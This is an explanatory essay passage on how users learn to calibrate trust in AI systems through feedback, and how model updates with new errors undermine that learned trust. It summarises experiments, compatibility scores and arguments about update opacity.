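An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the bugs. Such tasks can take hours, so they yield few checked answers. OpenAI reports that 70.2% of the users it studied had asked for work that would take a person more than an hour.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If each task takes four hours, a user gets five results a week, as many as the office worker gets in a day. At that rate, the Claude Code user needs 28 weeks to collect 139 results for one kind of task, but GPT-5.6 Sol will be available for less than 24 weeks. Collecting 139 results for each of six kinds would take more than three years.

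She can speed this up by running several agents at once. Among OpenAI's staff, the top 1% of daily users regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. But somebody still has to check the results. If each check takes an hour, 834 checks take almost 21 weeks of full-time work.

Checking every step of a task gives her more data, but it may teach her little more about how often whole tasks fail. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of ruining it, so that about 18% of tasks fail. To learn the failure rate per step to within half a percentage point, she has to check 1,522 steps, which make up 77 tasks. She then knows that between about 10% and 26% of tasks fail. Checking only the final results of 84 tasks would give her about the same precision. Checking steps is more useful when most failures come from one kind of step, because she can then check only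 that kind.

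## Do people learn an AI system's reliability by using it?

People can learn how reliable an AI system is by using it, but in experiments they have done so dependably only when they soon found out which of its answers were right. Even then, they learned less from each answer than an ideal statistician would.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, valid cues and an opportunity to learn them, largely explain when people learn an AI system's reliability by using it. Users need visible signs of which questions the system gets right, and enough checked answers to learn those signs.

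### Learning with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's reliance on a language model changes over five conversations. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They got about half right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again.

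The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. If students had learned from its record, those whose model had defended the right answer more often should have been more likely to switch to its answer.

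The other experiments varied this design. In the second, students didn't find out which answers were right. The third gave feedback to a random half of the students and made the test harder by using a fifth question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer. The fourth recruited adults online, always gave feedback and compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

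| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, student sure and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5, person fairly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
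| 4: Human adviser, person fairly sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

When students received feedback, the model's record greatly affected how often they followed it. Without feedback, they followed a model that had been wrong four times out of four about as often as one that had been right every time. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance.

Even with feedback, students learned less than they could have. In the first experiment, one group's model got all four of its first answers wrong. A statistician who began by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely would then expect the fifth answer to be right one time in six. Because there were only two possible answers, she would have kept her own, but 61% of these students switched to the model's. Some of this was indecision, since Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of such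 unsure students would have switched by chance. The students also knew something was wrong, rating the model's reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

The conversations with an articulate adviser made students more confident but not more accurate. In the first experiment, their average confidence in the fifth answer rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers went from 51% to 47%. Kahneman and Klein warned that feeling certain is a poor sign of skill.

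Students without feedback did notice some false claims. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. But the false claims didn't make them trust the model less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. They seem to have needed somebody else to confirm the error before drawing that conclusion.

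### Trust that starts high

In these experiments, reliance was high from the start and fell mainly when people saw errors. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation switched to its answer. After four conversations in which GPT-5 had been right, the figure was 90%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

That comparison may hide some learning, because the model was right more often in the first conversations than in the last. When Jones and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model was equally likely to be right, the share rose from 74% to 90%. So a good record probably adds some trust, though people already trust the model so much that there is little room for more.

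Whether high initial trust is a problem depends on how reliable the system is. If a model is right 95% of the time, users who trust it from the start are close to calibrated and need experience only to learn where it fails. If it is often wrong on the kind of question they ask, they have to see the errors before they will stop relying on it.

Students also seem to have learned from the hints' track record how reliable they were, without any conversation or rapport. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line hint claiming that a particular answer was correct. Among those given feedback, 25% followed the hint after four correct ones and 6% after four wrong ones. Conversation raised reliance at every level of accuracy, which is unhelpful when the adviser is wrong.

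The experiments have limits. Each person had five short conversations in one session, with no payment for right answers, and the model followed instructions to argue for false claims. Ordinary errors are less deliberate and much rarer, and they may be less persuasive. Four errors out of four are a far stronger signal than most users ever get, so people probably could not distinguish a 2% error rate from a 10% one after a similar number of conversations.

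Feedback is also often worse outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that people tend to ask a model about things they don't know, which makes its errors hard for them to spot. The results of dietary or financial advice take a long time to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the covering letter a model wrote. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

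### How far beliefs move after each answer

People can follow a system's advice for many reasons, so it helps to ask them directly how accurate they think it is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people this about a simulated AI system. Each participant completed ten trials each of checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. On every trial, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and found out whether it was right. They then stated, from 0 to 100, how accurate they expected the AI to be.

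The researchers compared these statements with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose someone believes that the system is right with probability p and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen S answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, her new belief should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

If p is 70% and S is 10, it is as though she had seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. One more wrong answer makes it seven right out of 11, so her belief should fall to about 64%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave her at about 67%.

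The value of S matters because someone with firm beliefs should adjust them less. Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. Someone who starts at 70% and expects to fall to 60% after one error has an S of 6. The researchers could estimate S this way in 440 of the 720 blocks of ten trials, so the benchmark came largely from participants' own predictions. For most of the other blocks, the researchers assumed an S of 10.

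People also carried beliefs about the system from one task to the next. For every ten points higher someone rated the system at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh, because a system's accuracy can differ between tasks. That may be too strict, because if systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning travel, some carry-over is reasonable and saves checking. Carry-over does harm when a system's strengths are uneven, because users then overrate the system on its weaker tasks.

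### Why an unchanged belief may hide learning

The average of "half as far" mostly reflects a few people moving a lot after each answer while most stayed put, rather than everyone moving a little. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found this when they reanalysed the same 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate*. The stated belief didn't change at all after 67.3% of trials.

People may have learned from the two-thirds of the evidence they seemed to ignore, because a number on a scale is only a rough measure of what someone believes. Suppose a participant thinks that the system is 80% accurate, holds this belief with an S of 10 and always rounds her reports to the nearest ten. If she sees four right answers in a row, Bayes' rule raises her belief to 81.8%, 83.3%, 84.6% and 85.7%. She reports 80, 80, 80 and 90, so her first three reports show no change even though she learned from every answer.

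People may also leave the slider alone because they are tired, have no incentive to move it, or think a two-point change is too small to report. In the data, these cases look the same as a real failure to learn.

The same caution applies to the reports that did change. On those trials, people moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required, but this doesn't show that their updating was close to ideal, because the figure leaves out all the small changes that people never reported. In the example, the participant's report jumps ten points after the fourth answer, although that answer changed her belief by only about one point.

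Some evidence points to real inertia. One group of participants never changed their stated belief over the 30 trials of a task, though the results they saw were as surprising as those everyone else saw. Their beliefs differed from the system's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points, so they didn't keep them because they were already right.

The others improved only slightly. Their estimates were about 30 points from the system's actual accuracy at the start of each task and still 21 points away after ten answers. They could have eliminated the gap by counting the right answers and reporting the share. Ten answers are too few to estimate future accuracy well, as the sample-size formula shows, but these participants didn't fully use even the evidence they had.

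People were more likely to change their reports after a surprising result, such as an error by a system they rated highly. They also changed them slightly more often in the first three trials of a task than in later ones. Neither knowledge of AI nor a liking for hard thinking predicted who would leave their reports unchanged.

### The effect of a few confident errors

People generally learn too little from each answer, but a run of bad errors can have a lasting effect. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then found out whether they had won. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look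 up the answers, which left the confidence figure as the main cue.

For one group, the system's stated confidence remained a valid cue throughout. The system was right 70% of the time, with a stated confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. The best available rule, accepting any answer with a confidence above 45%, gives a correct judgement about 91% of the time. Participants judged correctly 89% of the time. With a simple cue and immediate feedback, they learned within a few minutes to judge the answers almost as well as the best rule allows.

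Another group saw ten such questions, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% or more, then 45 normal questions. They ended up betting about five cents on average instead of seven, and they judged only 78% of answers correctly. After the errors, their winnings grew by 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the first group.

| Confident errors | Winnings from the 19th question on | Average bet after the 40th question |
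|---|---|---|
| None | 207 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents |

A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five such errors, people bet less for the rest of the game, even though their judgement of which answers were right had largely recovered by the last 20 questions. Right answers given with low confidence did less damage than wrong answers given with high confidence.

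The distrust also spread to questions on which the system was as good as before. In a version with both trivia and mathematics questions, the system made confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, so participants did take the subject into account, but more than half of the effect carried over.

"Lasting" here means until the end of a game that took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. The participants' caution was understandable, because nobody had told them the fault was over. A user who has seen five confident errors can't tell a brief fault from a permanent one without checking more answers.

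### Which error boundaries people can learn

Feedback is of limited use if the system's errors have no recognisable pattern. In their game about mental models, Bansal and colleagues gave players plenty of feedback and varied the pattern of errors. As objects passed along an assembly line, an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective, and players decided whether to accept its verdict. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object.

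The players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had chosen the rule for defects at random. They could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. On average they learned this, and their choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on.

One player's record shows how this happened. Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After an early loss, she stopped accepting its verdicts on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned to avoid those, but later made a mistake on a red one again. Only after about 45 rounds did she conclude that Marvin was unreliable on small circles of any colour. Until then her rules had been too narrow because she had tied each loss to the colour of the object involved.

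Players scored lower when the boundary consisted of two separate rules, such as "red squares and small circles", and when objects had more visible features. Noise also made learning harder, and its effect depended on where it occurred. Players still improved over time when Marvin was sometimes right about the problem objects but never wrong about the others. When it was wrong about 85% of the problem objects and 15% of the others, the share of players who chose correctly stayed near half.

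The pay-offs may explain part of this last result. Even a player who knew the pattern would gain on average only one cent for each ordinary object she accepted (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with four cents in the version without noise. She would also lose 16 cents on about one in seven of these objects, which could easily persuade her that her rule was wrong. Each condition also had only 25 players, before the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter.

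In most cases, users of real systems probably see errors on both sides of the boundary. A user may notice that a model often misreads scanned invoices, but it will sometimes misread a clean one too. Her rule is still useful, but each exception makes it harder to keep.

### Do language models have learnable boundaries?

Marvin's objects had at most a handful of features. People can ask a language model almost anything, so they have to guess from a few answers how it will do on very different questions. To study these guesses, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered another question and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after pairs, with questions from 79 kinds of task.

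For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They saw no connection between a question about law and one about geometry, for example. When they did see a connection, they tended to generalise in similar ways, and a fairly small language model could use the text of the questions to predict much of how they generalised. People expect roughly the same of a model as of a person. They assume that somebody who can answer university physics questions can also do elementary mathematics.

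A model that doesn't fit these expectations can mislead its users, even if it is better than its rivals on every question. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user of the weaker model soon sees its limits and asks it only arithmetic questions. A user of the stronger model sees it solve hard problems and asks it all three kinds of question. If she asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers she gets are wrong, while the user of the weaker model gets no wrong answers.

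They then used the collected guesses to estimate how well real models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences. But when the consequences were serious enough that people would use a model only if they were nearly certain of it, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a few good answers made people too sure of the rest.

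This ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and its successors can do many things it couldn't. A newer model that also handles single-variable calculus wouldn't mislead people in that particular way. The same mechanism could still apply to newer models, though, because it depends on where the remaining errors fall, not how many there are. If a model fails rarely and in places people wouldn't expect, its users have few errors to learn from and no good cue for predicting the next one.

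Jones and colleagues recorded conversations in which the newer GPT-5 defended a true answer, and it said something false in only 23 of them (4.8%). But 11 of those 23 were about the same question of whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The model repeatedly put the height of Mount Everest on such a ball at about 0.15 millimetres, when the correct figure is about 0.04.

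So these errors followed a pattern, but nobody would have guessed it from the model's other answers on physics. They also appeared in arguments for the right conclusion. A user who checked only the conclusion would have recorded a success each time and learned nothing about the faulty arithmetic. One question can't show how common such errors are, and the researchers used another language model to label the false statements. Still, the example shows why a record of right and wrong final answers can miss part of a model's error boundary.

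### When trust affects the next decision

People who get regular feedback may trust a system about the right amount on average and still rely on it at the wrong moments. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), medical doctors diagnosed 30 patients from written descriptions of symptoms. The doctors first chose a diagnosis on their own and were right 74% of the time. They then saw the diagnosis of a simulated AI assistant, which was right 71% of the time, and could change their answer. After each case they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant.

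When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Some of this may reflect differences between doctors, since a trusting doctor might accept more advice, right or wrong. But trust also changed from case to case, while the assistant produced its answers the same way throughout.

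The assistant gave an accurate confidence figure with each diagnosis, so diagnoses given at 90% were right about 90% of the time. This figure was a better cue than the doctors' general impression of the assistant, and they could have weighed it against their own knowledge of the case. Instead, their general impression seems to have affected how carefully they considered the advice.

Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use what they learn. Srinivasan and Thomason found that the assistant could partly compensate by giving reasons against its answer when people's trust was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across the doctors' task and a similar one with science questions. But people had to report their trust after every case, and inferring it from their behaviour alone wasn't accurate enough to replace those reports.

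### What experienced users can tell us

All these experiments were short. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of conversations over months or years could have quite different effects from five in one session. Someone who uses the same tool every day at work has time to notice recurring errors, compare notes with colleagues and see how earlier answers turned out.

Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions succeed more often when the user knows more about the subject, which gives Kahneman and Klein's account some support. A programmer who understands the code can see that a change is wrong as soon as she reads it, so she gets feedback that a beginner lacks. But she may also succeed more often because she sets clearer tasks or fixes the model's mistakes herself. Knowing the subject is also different from knowing the model, since even an expert programmer doesn't know the model on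 her first day with Claude Code.

The students' results are less encouraging about expertise. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable in a subject got more questions right on their own, but they were no harder to persuade to change an answer. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. These were undergraduates judging their own knowledge, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so professionals might do better.

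Comparing long-term users with new ones would test the effect of experience more directly, but people for whom a model works badly tend to stop using it, which skews the comparison. Suppose that 1,000 people start using a model, and it succeeds at 80% of tasks for half of them and 60% for the other half. After six months, 400 of the first group and 200 of the second are still using it. These remaining users have an average success rate of 73%, compared with 70% for a new intake, so they look more skilled even though nobody has learned anything.

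Following the same people over time removes this problem, but OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT so quickly that someone's first and sixth months with the product will often involve different models. If their success rate rises, the newer model may be the reason. A fairer test would compare long-term and new users on the same version, at the same time and on similar tasks, and would account for users who had left.

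How closely long-term users supervise a model is even harder to interpret. Someone who checks less after six months may have learned which answers are safe, or may have become complacent after a long run of good ones. The doctors who trusted their assistant most also accepted more of its errors. To distinguish learning from complacency, researchers would have to count the errors each user let through, which requires checking the answers that the user didn't.

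## What happens to learned trust when the model is replaced?

When a provider replaces a model, its users keep the beliefs they formed about the old one. Some of those beliefs remain true, but the users usually don't know which. Bansal and colleagues showed in an experiment that a more accurate model can make people's results worse if it fails on cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

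### An update in the middle of a game

In the experiment, players of the assembly-line game again had to learn when to accept Marvin's verdicts, this time over 150 rounds. At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors were on objects with a particular pair of features, such as blue squares. At round 75 the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time.

Three groups of players each received a different update. In the first group, Marvin became more accurate but still made errors on the same kind of object. In the second group, describing the errors took three features instead of two, but there were no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, having become reliable on large ones. In the third group, describing the errors also took three features, but the description covered some objects that the old version had judged correctly.

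Players in the last group earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their scores dropped after the update and settled again once they had learned the new pattern. Players whose update brought no new errors earned more than they would have without it.

The pay-offs help explain this. Players gain 4 cents for accepting a right verdict and lose 16 for accepting a wrong one. A player who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents per round with the old version and 3.4 with the new one, so the upgrade is worth at most 0.2 cents per round to her.

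An outdated rule can cost her much more than that. In the worst case, the new version makes all its errors on objects where she still accepts its verdict. In 100 rounds she then accepts 65 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones, which earns her 20 cents, or 0.2 cents per round, 3 cents per round less than before the update. After about five such rounds, she has lost as much as the upgrade could have earned her in the rest of the game.

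More generally, let g be what a user gains per task once she has learned the new version, and l what she loses per task while she still follows her old rule. If she spends r of her T tasks with the new version relearning, the update benefits her overall when

g × (T − r) > l × r

Relearning must therefore take up less than g/(g + l) of the new version's lifetime. With a gain of 0.2 cents and a loss of 3, the limit is one sixteenth. A bigger improvement gives her more time. If the new Marvin were right 95% of the time, the gain would be 0.6 cents and the worst-case loss 1 cent, so she could spend up to three eighths of its lifetime relearning.

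### Measuring how much an update preserves

The compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that survive an update, has this formula:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) × A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version and h₂ is the new one. A is 1 if the version's output for case x is right and 0 if wrong, and both sums run over all test cases. The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors and 0 if the new version gets every case wrong that the old one got right.

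The score counts every new error equally, although some may not matter to a particular user. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a user if it introduces no new errors in the cases where she trusts the system. New errors on younger patients wouldn't have hurt the doctor in the readmission example, because she worked through those files herself. A developer with millions of users can't track what each of them trusts, so the compatibility score is a more practical target.

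Bansal and colleagues tested whether a new model produced by ordinary training still gets right the cases the old one got right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000, to predict three things: whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would default and whether a hospital patient would die. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network. The table gives averages over 500 runs. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases by risk, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

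| Method | Task | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Loan default | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Loan default | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

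All six new classifiers ranked cases better than the old ones, yet they lost between 24% and 60% of the old ones' correct answers.

At the lowest compatibility score, 0.40, a new classifier can be right on at most 40% of the cases the old one got right, plus all the cases it got wrong. If the old one was right 70% of the time, the new one can be right at most 58% of the time. A better AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that the new classifier gave more right answers, because AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff a classifier uses to separate yes from no.

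Such low scores are impossible when both versions are very accurate. If the old version is right in a share a₁ of cases and the new one in a share a₂, the compatibility score is at least (a₁ + a₂ − 1)/a₁. For two versions that are right 50% and 60% of the time, this minimum is 20%. In the readmission example, with accuracies of 95% and 98%, the minimum is about 98%. The actual score is also about 98%, even though the old version was right in every case the new one got wrong.

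A user who skips checks where the old version did well needs to know what share of the new version's errors are on tasks the old version got right. If the old version is 95% accurate and the new one is 98% accurate, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so she can't work it out from the published accuracies.

### Training a model to make fewer new errors

A developer can reduce new errors by penalising them in training. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed adding a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

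new loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual loss, which is high when the model puts a low probability on the right answer. D, called dissonance, equals L on examples the old version got right and zero on the others. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty.

In effect, the formula gives extra weight to examples the old version got right. If λ is 4, each of these counts five times as much as an example it got wrong. Training therefore favors keeping the old version's correct answers over fixing its mistakes, which can reduce the new model's overall performance.

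Bansal and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying λ. At first, compatibility rose with little loss of performance. Beyond a certain point, further gains required much larger losses. A developer could therefore avoid some new errors with little loss of performance, but would have to give up a good part of the improvement to avoid nearly all of them.

Researchers have also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this pushes it to copy the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. Imitating the old model only where it was right avoids that problem.

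All these methods need the old model's outputs on the training examples, and they protect only the kinds of case those examples cover. If a user's main task is rare in the training data, the penalty does little to help her. Developers also have a commercial reason not to use them, since published test results show a fall in average performance but usually don't show new errors.

### From simple classifiers to language models

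The game shows that an update's new errors can outweigh its improvement in accuracy, but the game's figures don't carry over to language models. Marvin's players had only one short rule to learn and got feedback after every round, so they had learned a lot that an update could make obsolete, but they could also relearn quickly. Users of a language model usually know less precisely when it makes mistakes, so replacing it leaves them with less exact knowledge that is out of date. However, if they follow a rule that no longer holds, they may take weeks to find out.

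Whether a new model is worth the relearning also depends on how much better it is. Marvin's error rate fell by only a quarter, from 20% to 15%. When a new language model can do a task that the old one nearly always failed at, the benefit may outweigh months of relearning. On routine work that the old model already did well, new errors are more likely to outweigh the benefit.

New errors are also harder to define and count for language models. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but an updated model's summary can include an important clause that the old one missed and omit another. Language models also often answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, comparing it with itself gives a compatibility score of only about 90%. Researchers therefore have to compare any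 change after an update with this background variation.

Newer models can do worse on a whole task as well as on individual questions. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, tested how well Meta's Llama models imitate survey respondents. They gave a model a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked it to fill in a different one as that person. They checked whether the simulated answers to the two questionnaires were related in the same way as real people's answers.

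The newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures. A social scientist who had found that an earlier release worked well would have been wrong to assume that a later one worked at least as well. Lee and Wang tested a single family of models on a specialised task, so their results are weak evidence of how often newer models get worse. They also compared overall performance, which doesn't show which answers changed between releases. A model can improve overall and still make new errors.

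### Do people notice an update?

People who don't notice an update have no reason to revise what they learned from the old version. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice a change of model in a face-recognition tool for old photographs. They gave 252 people portraits of American Civil War soldiers and asked them to find other pictures of the same soldiers. Each person did eight searches, with one portrait appearing twice. For each search, the tool randomly used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or one from 2021.

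The newer model returned an average of 20 possible matches per search, and the older one returned 378. The newer model also found more of the correct matches and ranked them higher. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model seemed to be the same as in the previous search. The screen showed them the number of results for both searches.

They answered correctly 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. They said the model had changed after 57% of real changes and after 62% of the occasions when it had stayed the same, so their answers show a tendency to report changes but no ability to detect them.

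Participants mostly judged by how accurate each search had seemed. The number of results made no significant difference to their answers, although it was the most obvious clue. They may have expected the number of matches to vary with the portrait. Users of language models face the same difficulty, because they rarely ask the same question twice and can blame an unusual answer on the question.

Even so, participants rated the newer model more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100). They could apparently respond to better results without realising that a different model had produced them. The newer model helped them only a little. They found 63% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56% for the older model, but the photos they marked as matches were no more likely to be right.

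The participants had not used either model before the study, whereas someone who has used a tool every day for months has more experience to compare an update with. But the researchers kept asking participants whether the model had changed, and ordinary users get no such prompt.

Mohanty and colleagues then followed ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photos. The site had added the newer model and let people switch between it and the older one, without telling them how the two differed. Over two weeks, each person investigated ten photos and kept a diary. They preferred the newer model for 54 photos, the older one for 27 and a combination for the remaining 19.

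One user found a case in which the older model ranked a matching face second and the newer one didn't return it at all. The user could tell this was a new error because the old model was still available for comparison. When a provider removes the old model, a user who sees a failure can't easily tell whether the old model would have done better.

The users also formed conflicting theories about what had changed. One thought the newer model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the older one considered a wider range of features. Someone described the older model as slower, although both took equally long to return results, probably because its longer lists made searching feel slower. Ten volunteers are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but their diaries show that access to both models isn't always enough to learn how they differ.

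### How people respond when they know

Telling people about an update doesn't ensure that they adjust their reliance correctly. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) told participants about an update to an AI model halfway through a series of 30 predictions. Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous in one experiment and whether borrowers would default in two others. For each case, the model gave a prediction and highlighted the two features that had contributed most to it.

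After the update, the groups in each experiment saw the same predictions but different explanations. For some groups, the model still used the same features as before, while for others it used one or two different ones. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so any difference between the groups had to come from the explanations.

The change in explanations had no reliable effect on how often people's final answers matched the model's. In the loan experiments, where most people had some idea of which features mattered, it did affect how much they said they trusted the model. Stated trust tended to rise when the model switched from features such as the applicant's home state to income and credit score, and to fall when it switched the other way. Wang and Yin found no such effect in the mushroom experiment, where few people could judge the explanations.

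The predictions were identical, so the extra trust in a model whose reasons looked more sensible didn't reflect any difference in reliability on these cases. But a model that predicts default from the month in which someone opened a credit account might do badly on other cases, so some caution about it would be reasonable. The experiment can't separate this caution from a preference for familiar reasons.

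People who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think that the update had made the model more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people assume updates are improvements and that bigger changes mean bigger improvements. If so, a large change in a model's behaviour could increase trust just when experience with the old model is least useful. The result comes from the minority of participants who had best understood the old model, so it may not apply to everyone.

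Examples can help people recognise harmful updates, but the choice of examples matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained an agent to collect coloured balls on a board while avoiding lava. They corrected its moves over five rounds. After each round, the researchers selected the ready-made agent that best matched the corrections as a replacement, which most participants could accept or reject.

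Some participants watched the old and new agents play on the board they had just corrected. Others watched them on a board where the two agents' scores differed most. When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, 42% of the first group's choices were right, compared with 73% of the second group's. The researchers had warned all participants that updates could make the agent worse.

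Seeing the familiar board still helped participants judge play on that board. When an update improved play there, participants who saw the familiar board recognised the improvement 90% of the time, compared with 78% for those who saw the contrasting board. Someone who retries a request that went wrong last week learns whether the new model handles that request, but little about what the model has become worse at.

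Accepting updates by default is reasonable if most of them help. In a group that had to take every update, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score. But people who expect improvement may not notice the other 35%. These agents played a simple game and their behaviour was easy to watch, so harmful updates to a language model are probably harder to recognise.

### Do users need to know why a model changed?

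Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that updates create a new kind of opacity, "update opacity", in which users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. This is different from not knowing how the system reached a particular answer.

Hatherley gives the example of a doctor whose diagnostic system gives one diagnosis for a patient and then, after an update, a different one for another patient whose symptoms and history are the same in every relevant respect. The developer may have retrained the system on better data, but even small changes to training data can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so the newer diagnosis isn't automatically right. Hatherley concludes that the doctor may need to know how and why the system's reasoning changed to decide which diagnosis to believe.

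One reply is that she should follow whichever version is more reliable. This is close to computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, even if she can't follow its reasoning. Hatherley considers this view for disagreements between a doctor and a system, and objects that reliability depends on which cases one looks at. One party may be more reliable for the whole population and the other for a particular group of patients, with no obvious reason to prefer either comparison.

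The readmission example shows that this objection also applies to two versions of a system. The old version made 50 errors on younger patients and the new one made 20 on elderly patients, so they disagree about 70 patients. The new version is right about 50 of them, or 71%. The old version is right about the other 20, all of them elderly. When the two disagree about an elderly patient, following the new version would therefore be a mistake, even though its overall record is better.

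But the example also weakens Hatherley's conclusion that users need to know why a system changed. The doctor could make the right choice if she knew where the new version had become worse, even if nobody could explain the reason. An explanation without error rates would help her less, because learning that the new version gives more weight to recent blood tests wouldn't tell her whether its predictions for elderly patients had become better or worse.

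Explanations are more valuable when nobody has tested the model on the relevant group. If the developer says the new training data left out one hospital's elderly patients, the doctor has good reason to be careful with those patients before she sees any errors. But Wang and Yin's results suggest people can misread a change in explanation as a sign of greater accuracy. Explanations would need to help users choose which cases to check, and the results of those checks should determine how much users rely on the system.

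Hatherley considers several remedies, including explanations of how a model has changed, regular reports on its performance and training for compatibility, but finds risks or limits in each. He also notes that copies of one system can come to behave differently if hospitals update them on data from their own patients. A doctor who moves to another hospital may then find that a system with the same name makes mistakes on different cases.

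### How much should old experience count?

A user who knows about an update can keep her whole record of the old version, discard it, or count each old answer as a fraction of a new one. The last option gives

estimated accuracy = (w × c_old + c_new) / (w × n_old + n_new)

Here n is the number of checked answers for each version, and c is the number that were right. The weight w runs from 0, where the old record doesn't count, to 1, where it counts in full, as if the two versions were the same. Statisticians use a closely related method, called a "power prior", to combine data from earlier studies with new data.

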